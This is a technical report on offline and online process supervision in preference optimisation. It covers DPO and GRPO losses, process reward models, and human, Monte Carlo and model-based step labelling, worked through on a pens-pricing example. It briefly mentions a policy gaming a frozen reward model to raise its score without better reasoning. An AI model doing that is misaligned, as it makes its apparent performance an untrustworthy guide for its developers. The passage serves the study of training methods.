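# Offline and online process supervision in preference optimisation, and what each costs in compute

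## What do offline and online mean when reasoning steps are supervised?

Process supervision trains a language model on judgements of the separate steps in its written reasoning, rather than on a judgement of its final answer alone. Researchers developed it mainly for mathematics, where a reader can check each line of working. The supervision is offline if the judgements exist before training starts, as labels or scores in a file, and online if the training program computes them during training from the model's current output or state. The two methods differ in how much compute they use, how much of the supervision people can inspect beforehand, and how well the judgements still fit the model after training has changed it.

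A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe such a model as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

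Here $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable parameters and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$. The prefix is the prompt plus the solution so far. A step is a unit larger than a token, usually one line of working, that someone can judge separately.

### Judging the answer and judging the steps

Take a simple problem. Pens cost £3 each. A customer orders twelve, gets 25% off the price of the pens, and pays £2 for delivery. What is the total? A model writes:

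1. 12 × £3 = £36
2. 25% of £36 = £9
3. £36 − £9 = £25
4. £25 + £2 = £27

The first error is in step 3, which should give £27. Step 4 adds correctly but starts from the wrong number, so the model answers £27 instead of £29.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) uses "outcome supervision" for feedback on the final result and "process supervision" for feedback on each intermediate step. The pens solution gets a single label of incorrect under outcome supervision, and four labels, one per step, under process supervision. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to mark the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a move that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before that one counts as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect. Steps 1 and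 2 of the pens solution are therefore labelled correct, and steps 3 and 4 incorrect. Step 4 is labelled incorrect even though its sum is valid, because each label applies to the whole solution up to that step.

Outcome supervision also misses errors that cancel. If the model had followed "£36 − £9 = £25" with "£25 + £2 = £29", its final answer would have been right despite two errors. Uesato and colleagues measured how often correct answers came with faulty reasoning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems much like the pens one. They compared a model that reinforcement learning had trained on final answers alone with a model trained to imitate human-written solutions, which they count as process supervision. The two got nearly the same share of answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. Among the problems with correct answers, though, the outcome-trained model had faulty reasoning in 19.8% of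 cases and the imitating model in 11.4%. Those last two figures are noisy, ranging from 7.9% to 31.7% and from 4.8% to 18.0% respectively, depending on whether one rater or both had to find an error. The gap reappeared, at 12.4% against 4.4%, when a reward model picked the best of many sampled solutions.

Human labels are slow to collect, so researchers usually train a second model on them. A process reward model (PRM) takes the problem and the first $t$ steps and returns a score. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the common form as

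$$r_t = \sigma\big(f(x, s_{1:t})\big)$$

where $s_{1:t}$ are the steps so far, $f$ is the model's raw output and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Some newer PRMs write a critique of the step before they score it. An outcome reward model can also produce a number at every step, and Uesato and colleagues trained one that did, but its number estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Their PRM estimated the chance that the steps so far are correct. A solver can recover from a bad step, so the two need not agree.

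Step scores are attractive in practice because they give more frequent feedback than a final-answer check, which gives one number for a solution that may run to hundreds of tokens. *VeriGate* (2026) presents process supervision as a remedy for such sparse rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) defines the difference precisely. With an outcome reward, every token except the last has reward zero, so the total reward still to come is the same from any point in the solution. With a process reward, each step-ending token has its own reward, so the total still to come depends on the position in the solution. If a correct step earns 1 and an incorrect step 0, the total still to come in the pens solution is 2 for tokens in the first step, 1 in the second, and 0 in the third and fourth. With an outcome reward, it is 0 throughout.

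### The DPO loss

Another form of supervision is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt, or two next steps from the same prefix, with the better one marked. From the prefix that ends with the £9 discount, "£36 − £9 = £27" would be the preferred step and "£36 − £9 = £25" the rejected one. The mark doesn't record how much better the preferred option is, so a £2 error counts the same as a hopelessly wrong approach.

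Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. Before Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues published *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the usual procedure had two stages. Developers fitted a reward model $r$ to human preferences, then used reinforcement learning to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

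The first term is the average reward of the policy's outputs. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model, usually from before preference training. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The policy that maximises this quantity has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\Big)$$

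The trouble is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. They then put this into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What is left is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model:

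$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta \left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

The preferred response is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. In the formula for $m$, the first logarithm measures how much more probable the preferred response is under the policy than under the reference model, and the second does the same for the rejected response. Their difference, scaled by $\beta$, is the margin $m$. Applying $-\log\sigma$ to the margin gives a loss that is large when the policy has moved towards the rejected response and close to zero when it has moved firmly towards the preferred one. The penalty for drift is no longer a separate term. It enters implicitly through the reference model in the two denominators, as *A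 Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out.

The older objective averages over responses that the policy writes, so the program has to sample them throughout training. The DPO loss instead averages over $\mathcal{D}$, a stored set of pairs. For each pair, the program passes both texts through the model, reads off the probabilities of their tokens and adjusts the parameters, without generating new text. The reference model's probabilities for these texts never change, so the program can compute them once and store them. Lambert estimates in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this halves peak memory.

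One thing in DPO does move during training. Each pair's contribution to the update has the weight

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big), \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that the reference model gives the correct subtraction a probability of 0.5 and the wrong one 0.2. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so the margin is zero and the $\sigma$ term is 0.5. Later the policy gives the two steps 0.7 and 0.05. The margin is now 0.17 and the $\sigma$ term has fallen to 0.46. The pair keeps its label but gets slightly less weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

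However, Wang and colleagues show that every token within a response gets the same weight. If the pair consists of two whole solutions to the pens problem, the loss lowers the probability of the correct "£36" in the rejected solution with the same weight as the wrong "£25". The exception is any opening that the two solutions share word for word, where the upward and downward pushes cancel. Losses that work on single steps exist largely to address this equal weighting.

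### The GRPO advantage

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, depends on new samples. For each question the program draws a group of $G$ solutions from the current policy, or from a very recent copy of it, and scores each one. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, every token $t$ of solution $i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

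The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative advantage. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), compares each reward with an estimate from an extra "value model" about the same size as the policy. GRPO compares each reward with the group average instead, which saves the memory a value model would need.

Suppose the policy writes four solutions to the pens problem and only one reaches the correct answer, £29. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, including one that answers £27. Later, three solutions in four are right, and the £27 answer gets −1.73, although its reward is still 0. These advantages can't be stored in advance because they depend on the other solutions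 the policy writes at the time. When all four solutions are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group adds nothing to the update.

*DeepSeekMath* also includes a process-supervised version. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of the sampled solutions, and the program normalises those scores across the group. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end of the solution.

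The formula varies between papers. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, while *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) only subtracts the mean.

### Where the solutions come from, and when the signal is computed

DPO on a stored dataset and GRPO on new samples differ in several respects at once, and it is easy to run these together. *DeepSeekMath* has a general formula for the update that helps to pull them apart:

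$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \left[ \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} GC(q,o,t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}) \right]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the source of the questions $q$ and solutions $o$, and $T$ is the number of tokens in a solution. $GC$, the gradient coefficient, is the credit the update gives each token. In plain imitation of written solutions, it is 1 for every token. In DPO it is the pair weight above, positive for the preferred response and negative for the rejected one. In GRPO it comes from the advantage. Whether the solutions in $\mathcal{D}$ come from a fixed set or from the current policy is therefore a separate choice from whether the judgement behind $GC$ is made before or during training.

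The literature uses "offline" and "online" to describe both the source of the feedback and the source of the solutions. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) calls a method online if the preference signal arrives in real time and offline if it comes from storage. The survey uses "on-policy" and "off-policy" for the source of the responses. In *DeepSeekMath*, by contrast, "online" means that the solutions come from the current policy. Zhao and colleagues note that in reinforcement learning, "offline" usually means optimisation from a fixed dataset with no fresh interaction. Uesato and colleagues use "online" for human annotations of model-written solutions, even though they collected the annotations once, on solutions from one fine-tuned model, and the PRM they trained on them stayed fixed. From here on, this report uses "on-policy" for solutions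 that the current policy writes, and "offline" and "online" for the step signal.

The name of the loss does not determine either choice. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an online DPO in which the current model writes two responses, another language model picks the better one, and the current model is trained on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss. GRPO is less flexible. Lanchantin and colleagues ran it only on samples from the current policy because they considered its theory for older samples unclear. Using a PRM does not determine the choice either. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which covers models that look up documents as they reason, PRM scores guide a search that builds preference pairs. In Math-Shepherd, an earlier system that Zheng and colleagues describe, the scores served directly as rewards for PPO.

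One pairing is impossible: a solution that the policy has yet to write cannot already have a label. The scorer can be old, but its scores on new solutions have to be new. That leaves these combinations:

| Combination | Solutions | Step signal | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed solutions, fixed labels | Collected before training | Computed before training | Solutions and labels |
| Fixed solutions, recomputed weights | Collected before training | Labels from before training, weights from the policy's current state | Solutions and labels, but not how much each counts |
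| Fresh solutions, frozen PRM | Sampled from the current policy | Scores computed during training | The PRM |
| Fresh solutions, updated PRM | Sampled from the current policy | Scores computed during training by a PRM that also trains | Only the rule or labels behind the PRM's updates |
| Refreshes in rounds | Sampled anew at the start of each round | Computed anew each round | Solutions and labels, until the next round |

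When both the solutions and the labels are fixed, the faulty pens solution stays in the file with step 3 marked wrong. The program trains on it the same way throughout, even if the policy stopped making that subtraction error long ago. This growing mismatch between a fixed signal and the policy it trains is called staleness.

The distinction between offline and online is slightly less sharp when weights are recomputed during training. Plain DPO is the simplest case, because its labels are fixed but the weight on each pair changes. When the pairs are pairs of next steps, this becomes a weight on a step. DPO is still usually called offline because training adds no new judgements of solutions. An offline schedule fixes the weights too, using a stored table or rule that sets before training how strongly each step or pair will count.

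In online training, the policy writes its own solutions. It might add the delivery charge first to get £38, then take 25% off that total to reach £28.50. No stored label covers that mistake, so a process reward model (PRM) has to score it during training. If the PRM is frozen, it still gives an online signal, but it isn't updated on the policy's new solutions. A policy that trains against it can find ways to raise the score without reasoning any better, which is reward hacking.

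One response is to update the PRM as the policy changes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which derives step rewards from final-answer labels and updates the reward model on the policy's own solutions. *DeepSeekMath* describes a slower method, motivated by the concern that an old reward model may not be enough to supervise the current policy. The method periodically builds a new training set for the reward model from the policy's latest samples, mixes in 10% of older data, and resets the reference model to the current policy. Whether updating is worthwhile seems to depend on the starting model. Uesato and colleagues retrained their reward model after every iteration when they started from a prompted model, but kept it fixed when they started from a fine-tuned one, because retraining had made no significant difference there in early experiments.

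Training in rounds makes the choice between offline and online a matter of degree. Lanchantin and colleagues use one model to write solutions and another to train, and copy the trained parameters across after every $s$ updates. If $s$ is infinite, all the solutions come from the starting model and DPO is offline. If $s$ is 1, every update uses solutions from the latest model. They also tried 5, 10 and 100. They reward whole answers, but the same setting would control how often step labels are renewed. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses a similar scheme, in which the current policy writes each new batch and is then trained on it with the standard DPO loss. A round can also renew only one component, for example by using the same PRM to score new solutions from the policy.

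## How are reasoning steps labelled before training?

Step labels made before training come from human annotators, a model that completes partial solutions many times, stronger models that grade steps, or software that checks steps. The automatic methods produce far more labels than people can, but those labels tend to be noisier, and some measure something other than whether a step is correct.

### Human labels and PRM800K

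Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first major mistake in each solution. To choose the annotators, they tested 91 candidates on solutions where three of the researchers agreed about the first mistake, and kept the 21 who got at least three out of four right. They later discarded the work of four of those 21 because they disagreed too often with other annotators. This left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. At first the researchers also asked annotators to correct the faulty step, but annotators often stayed too close to the reference solution even when the model had taken a different, valid route.

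OpenAI had people label reasoning steps on a much larger scale for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Its dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K. A model based on GPT-4 wrote all the solutions. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They could see the final answer but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one way of solving the problem.

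In the first phase, labellers judged several alternative next steps at each point. This was slow because the alternatives were repetitive and solutions got stuck in strings of reasonable remarks that made no progress. The second phase, which supplied about 95% of the labels, used complete solutions in ten batches. OpenAI looked for "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which its best PRM so far rated highly despite their wrong final answers, so the PRM must have scored at least one step in each wrongly. In a smaller experiment, where a large PRM replaced the human labellers, this kind of selection needed about 2.6 times less data than uniform sampling. The selection also skewed the dataset towards wrong answers. Only 13.2% of the second-phase solutions end correctly, although 74.1% of their steps are correct.

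Labelling in the second phase stopped at the first negative step. A labeller would mark steps 1 and 2 of the pens solution, reject "£36 − £9 = £25", and never label step 4. This saved work, since without an answer key, finding the first mistake takes the same effort as deciding whether the whole solution is right. It also simplified the comparison with outcome supervision, because the step labels added only the location of the first mistake. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, likewise deleted all steps after the first error from their automatically labelled data, to avoid confusing the model.

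### Monte Carlo labels

Monte Carlo labelling replaces the annotator with repeated sampling. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A model known as the completer takes the prefix that ends with the step and writes $K$ continuations, each running to a final answer $a_j$. A program compares these with the known answer $a^*$. The soft label is the fraction that match:

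$$\hat q_t = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation matches and 0 if none does. With invented counts and $K = 8$, the pens solution might come out like this:

| Prefix ends with | Continuations that reach £29 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × £3 = £36 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 25% of £36 = £9 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| £36 − £9 = £25 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
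| £25 + £2 = £27 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

After the faulty subtraction, one continuation corrects the mistake and reaches the right answer. That single success is enough to give the subtraction a hard label of 1, which marks it as correct, so the hard labels place the first error one step too late.

Soft labels have sampling error. If the completer's true success rate from a prefix is $q$, a label estimated from $K$ continuations has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/K}$. For a true rate of 0.75 and eight continuations, this is about 0.15. The label would equal the true rate in only 31% of such trials, and would be 0.5 or lower in 11%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations.

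Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, therefore train on the counts instead of the fraction. Their PRM predicts a distribution over the success rate, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the training loss rewards it for giving a high probability to the observed $K$ successes in $N$ trials:

$$p(K \mid N, \alpha, \beta) = \binom{N}{K} \frac{B(K+\alpha,\; N-K+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

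where $B$ is the Beta function. The PRM can then express low confidence in a score. When it chose among 16 solutions to visual reasoning problems, accuracy was on average 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with a PRM trained on fractions. Some of that gain may come from the selection rule, which also penalised uncertain steps. The method works only if the dataset keeps the raw counts.

Hard labels can become less accurate with more sampling, because a single successful continuation marks a step as correct. If a completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the chance that the step is labelled correct is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. Math-Shepherd found this effect when it compared automatic labels with manual ones for 160 steps from GSM8K. With four continuations, 86% of the hard labels were right. That share fell with more continuations, while soft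 labels moved closer to the manual ones. Math-Shepherd still trained its PRM on hard labels, which were simpler to use and gave about the same performance.

### Finding the first error with fewer samples

Sampling from every prefix takes a lot of compute when solutions are long. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduce the number of samples with OmegaPRM, which uses binary search to find the first error. It takes a solution with a wrong answer and samples $k$ continuations from the midpoint. If any continuation reaches the correct answer, OmegaPRM treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half. It repeats this until a single step remains. For a solution of $M$ steps, the number of continuations grows with $k \log M$ instead of $kM$. With 16 steps and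 eight continuations per test, that is 32 continuations instead of 128.

The binary search relies on every test being correct. Suppose the error is in step 3 of 16, and the completer recovers from it 5% of the time. There is then a 34% chance that at least one of the eight continuations sampled after step 8 succeeds, in which case the program marks the first eight steps correct and looks for the error among the last eight. On hard problems, the program can make the opposite mistake. If the completer succeeds only 10% of the time even when every step up to the midpoint is correct, there is a 43% chance that all eight continuations fail and the program looks for an error among those correct steps. Sampling at every step might expose such mistakes, since successes could reappear after the supposed error, but binary search skips most of those steps. Luo and colleagues tried to limit both problems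 by removing questions too easy or too hard for the model.

OmegaPRM also reuses its samples. It stores all continuations (also known as rollouts) in a tree, where each node is a prefix and each branch is a step or run of steps, and it can start a new search from a stored continuation. To choose one, it uses a score

$$Q(s,r) = \alpha^{1-\mathrm{MC}(s)} \, \beta^{\mathrm{len}(r)/L}$$

plus a bonus for prefixes that it has rarely visited. $\mathrm{MC}(s)$ is the success fraction from prefix $s$, $\mathrm{len}(r)$ is the length of continuation $r$ in tokens, and the constants are $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $L = 500$. A 500-token continuation scores 0.76 if it starts from a prefix with a success rate of 0.75, but 0.49 if the rate is 0.125. The search therefore favours mistakes that the model should have been able to avoid, much as OpenAI favoured convincing wrong answers. For the same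 compute, Luo and colleagues got 15 million labels from OmegaPRM and 200,000 from sampling at every step, a 75-fold difference. Many of those labels share prefixes, however, so they are less varied than labels on separate solutions. The PRM trained on a random 1.5 million of them.

OmegaPRM runs eight continuations for every test, even when the result is clear. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) starts with six and adds more only where the estimate is uncertain. Its program groups the continuations by length and by the model's confidence in them, then samples more for the most uncertain group. It stops when the estimate is certain enough, when every group has settled, or when the total reaches 32. At a true success rate of 0.5, going from 6 to 32 continuations cuts the standard error from 0.20 to 0.09. The final label weights each group by its number of continuations,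 so it equals the plain fraction of successes. Adaptive sampling therefore changes the label's precision but not what it measures. A PRM trained on about 200,000 of the resulting examples helped a 9-billion-parameter model reach 76.2% on MATH500, a 500-problem test set. This is weak evidence about unseen problems, because the paper also lists MATH500 as a source of its training problems.

### Correctness and success rate

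A human label and a Monte Carlo label answer different questions. A correctness label records whether the steps so far are right. A success-rate label estimates

$$V^{\mu}(x, s_{1:t}) = \Pr\nolimits_{y \sim \mu}\big(\text{final answer correct} \mid x, s_{1:t}\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the completer and $y$ its continuation. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a value model, which predicts future success, whereas they think a PRM should judge the current step.

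The difference between a step's label and its correctness matters most when the completer has a systematic weakness. Suppose a completer always leaves out the delivery charge. Given the correct steps "12 × £3 = £36", "25% of £36 = £9" and "£36 − £9 = £27", it answers £27 in all eight completions from each step, so every step gets a label of 0. With a completer that includes the charge, they might all get a label of 1. Sampling more completions doesn't help, because the label is already an accurate estimate of what the first completer would do.

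Math-Shepherd found that larger completers gave labels closer to human ones, and that a completer gave much worse labels when the test questions were removed from its training data. Even a perfect estimate gives the completer's success rate, which may differ from that of the policy in training. If the completer is an early copy of the policy, the estimate can go out of date as the policy improves.

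The two kinds of label also require different ways of combining step scores into a score for the whole solution. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, it makes sense to multiply the scores or take the lowest. A success rate already estimates the chance of reaching the correct final answer, so multiplying success rates counts the same risk several times. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while products and minimums worked better for PRMs trained on human or model judgements.

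Some human labels reflect more than whether a step is correct. Uesato and colleagues count any step that the solver would have to undo as a major mistake, and PRM800K's positive label requires progress as well as correctness. Unlike Monte Carlo labels, neither depends on what one particular model would write next.

### Labels from stronger models and from software

A stronger model can label each step's correctness directly, without sampling continuations. *PRO-Step* uses QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. Its research team relabelled 50 trajectories by hand and agreed with 84% of the model's step labels. A second check used a frontier model and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps. The criterion for reasoning steps was whether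 they added useful new information, which is more subjective than whether a subtraction is right.

Some pipelines use a second model to check the labels. In *StepSafe* (2026), which covers the safety of AI agents' actions, GPT-5.6 proposes each label. A separate model, given the same history but not GPT-5.6's reasoning, then accepts, revises or rejects the label. Finally, a program checks that every quotation in the label appears in the history and that the label doesn't refer to later events. SPARE, which Zheng and colleagues list among the methods without human step labels, uses a reference solution to guide the grading.

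Finding the first error seems harder for models than judging steps one by one. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, tested this by planting errors in chains of logical steps that a symbolic prover had verified. They corrupted one step in each chain and recomputed everything after it, just as the pens solution carries £25 forward to £27. The prover then confirmed that the corrupted step didn't follow from the earlier ones. On 100 such chains, Gemini 3.1, the best of five models, classified 94.1% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 82.5% of chains. GPT-5 scored 86.6% and 57.5%. Planted errors have exact labels, but they cover only the kinds of mistake in the researchers' templates.

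Proof checkers can also label solutions that a model has written freely. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step with a line in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts only valid code, and marks the step incorrect if the checker rejects the line. The label therefore depends on the translation. In one example, a step correctly used the fact that $x - y$ divides $x^m - y^m$, but it was marked incorrect because the Lean line named the relevant theorem in a form that the installed library did not accept.

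Steps written as code can be labelled by running them. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats each function as a step. One model splits a reference program into functions, and a strong code model writes unit tests for each of them. The pipeline keeps a test only if the reference function passes it and the result depends on that function's output. To label a function from a new program, the pipeline inserts it into the reference program, leaves all the other functions unchanged, and runs the tests, so a bug elsewhere in the new program can't affect the label. Of the functions that could be tested, 83.2% kept at least one valid test, and the rest received no label.

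Function labels sometimes conflict with the result for the whole program. In the training set for one model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct, 1,428 of 6,573 programs passed the full test suite even though at least one function failed its own tests. Nechnech and colleagues kept these programs because removing them reduced the benefit of step-level training. They also tried labelling functions with a language model instead of tests, but it marked too many functions as failing, and the policy trained on those labels performed worse.

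### How much noise is there?

Human labels are noisy too, especially when the final answer is right. Uesato and colleagues' annotators agreed on the first error in 92% of the training solutions they labelled twice, with a kappa of 0.915. When they judged whether solutions with correct answers contained any error, agreement was 87%, but kappa was only 0.34. Mistakes are usually more clear-cut when the final answer is wrong. PRM800K consists mostly of solutions with wrong answers, so its labellers probably had the easier task.

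Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team compared the main labelling methods by training a 7-billion-parameter PRM on labels from each. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there is none. A PRM's F1 score on this test is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without. The researchers also had each PRM choose the best of eight solutions and measured how often its choice had the right answer.

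| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Stronger model, same Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Humans, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two rows with Qwen data give the cleanest comparison because only the labels differ. The human labels cover different solutions, so their lead may partly reflect the data. Monte Carlo labels did best on the easy GSM8K problems, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2 for human labels, but fell far behind on the olympiad-level ones.

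The ranking nearly reverses in the last column, where the differences are small and none of the PRMs beat a majority vote, at 66.2%. A PRM can choose a solution with the right answer without finding the faulty steps in it. On ProcessBench solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data found the error in 3.8% of cases, against 38.2% for the one trained on PRM800K. Math-Shepherd and Luo et al. both judged PRMs mainly by the final answers the PRMs selected, which may help explain why both found their automatic labels better than PRM800K. Math-Shepherd also notes that its dataset was four times larger and closer to its own models' solutions.

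To reduce the noise, Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions where the Monte Carlo labels and a stronger model agreed on where the error was. About 40% of the data remained, and a PRM trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the stronger model's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on data filtered this way, reached an F1 of 73.5. The filter may discard many of the hardest cases, where the two methods are most likely to disagree.

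Results on soft and hard labels conflict. Luo and colleagues' PRM classified 70.1% of steps correctly with soft labels and 63.3% with hard ones. Zhang and colleagues saw little difference on unfiltered data, but hard labels did much better after filtering. They suggest that soft labels make the training signal less clear by giving many correct steps a value below 1. They also tried requiring more than one success out of eight before counting a step as correct, and performance fell as they raised the threshold.

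## How do fixed step labels enter a preference loss?

The plain DPO loss has no term for step labels, because it compares two whole responses and gives every token in a response the same weight. Researchers have found several ways to use the labels anyway. Step-DPO narrows the comparison to a single step. Full-Step-DPO compares whole solutions but weights their steps differently. SPARE uses the labels only to choose which solutions to pair, and Step-KTO trains on each labelled step without pairing it.

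### Step-DPO

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, kept the DPO loss and changed what it compares. Most wrong solutions start correctly, so rejecting the whole text also discourages good steps. Their loss compares a correct next step $s_w$ with an incorrect one $s_l$ after the same correct prefix:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid x, s_{1:k-1})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_w \mid x, s_{1:k-1})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_l \mid x, s_{1:k-1})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_l \mid x, s_{1:k-1})}\right)\right]$$

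The prefix $s_{1:k-1}$ appears only as a condition, so the loss neither rewards nor penalises the steps in it.

To build a pair, the reference model writes a solution, and a program keeps it if the answer is wrong. GPT-4 or a person then finds the first error, which in the pens solution is "£36 − £9 = £25". The reference model writes new continuations from the prefix that ends with the £9 discount, and the program keeps those that reach £29. The first step of one of these continuations, "£36 − £9 = £27", becomes the preferred step. GPT-4 or a person may also check that step, since a right answer can follow a faulty step. The pair does not include the final addition. Lai and colleagues built about 10,000 pairs this way.

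The reference model wrote the preferred steps because it gives a low probability to corrections written by people or by GPT-4, which makes them hard to learn from. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with GPT-4's corrections raised its MATH score from 54.8% to 55.1%, while training it with its own corrections raised the score to 55.8%.

Suppose that training has raised the log-probability of "£36 − £9 = £27" by 0.4 relative to the reference model and lowered that of "£36 − £9 = £25" by 0.6. If the reference probabilities were 0.5 and 0.2, the policy now gives the two steps about 0.75 and 0.11. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin and loss are

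$$m = 0.1 \times \big(0.4 - (-0.6)\big) = 0.1, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(0.1) \approx 0.644$$

At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model, the loss is 0.693. The gradient for this pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_w \mid x, s_{1:k-1}) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_l \mid x, s_{1:k-1})\big]$$

The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ sets the size of the update. Two simple ways to make the pair count for more are to raise $\beta$ or to multiply the pair's loss by a weight.

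| Setting | Margin | Loss | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.0475 |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 0.2 | 0.598 | 0.0900 |
| $\beta = 0.1$, weight 2 | 0.1 | 1.289 | 0.0950 |

Doubling the weight doubles the gradient, but doubling $\beta$ multiplies it by only 1.9, because the margin also grows and $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks. The difference matters more later in training, when a step's log-ratio can become large because the step has many tokens. With log-ratios of +4 and −6, doubling $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the gradient factor from 0.027 to 0.024. A larger $\beta$ therefore strengthens the update early on and weakens it once the policy clearly separates the two steps. This complicates any offline schedule that gives each pair its own $\beta$.

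### Full-Step-DPO

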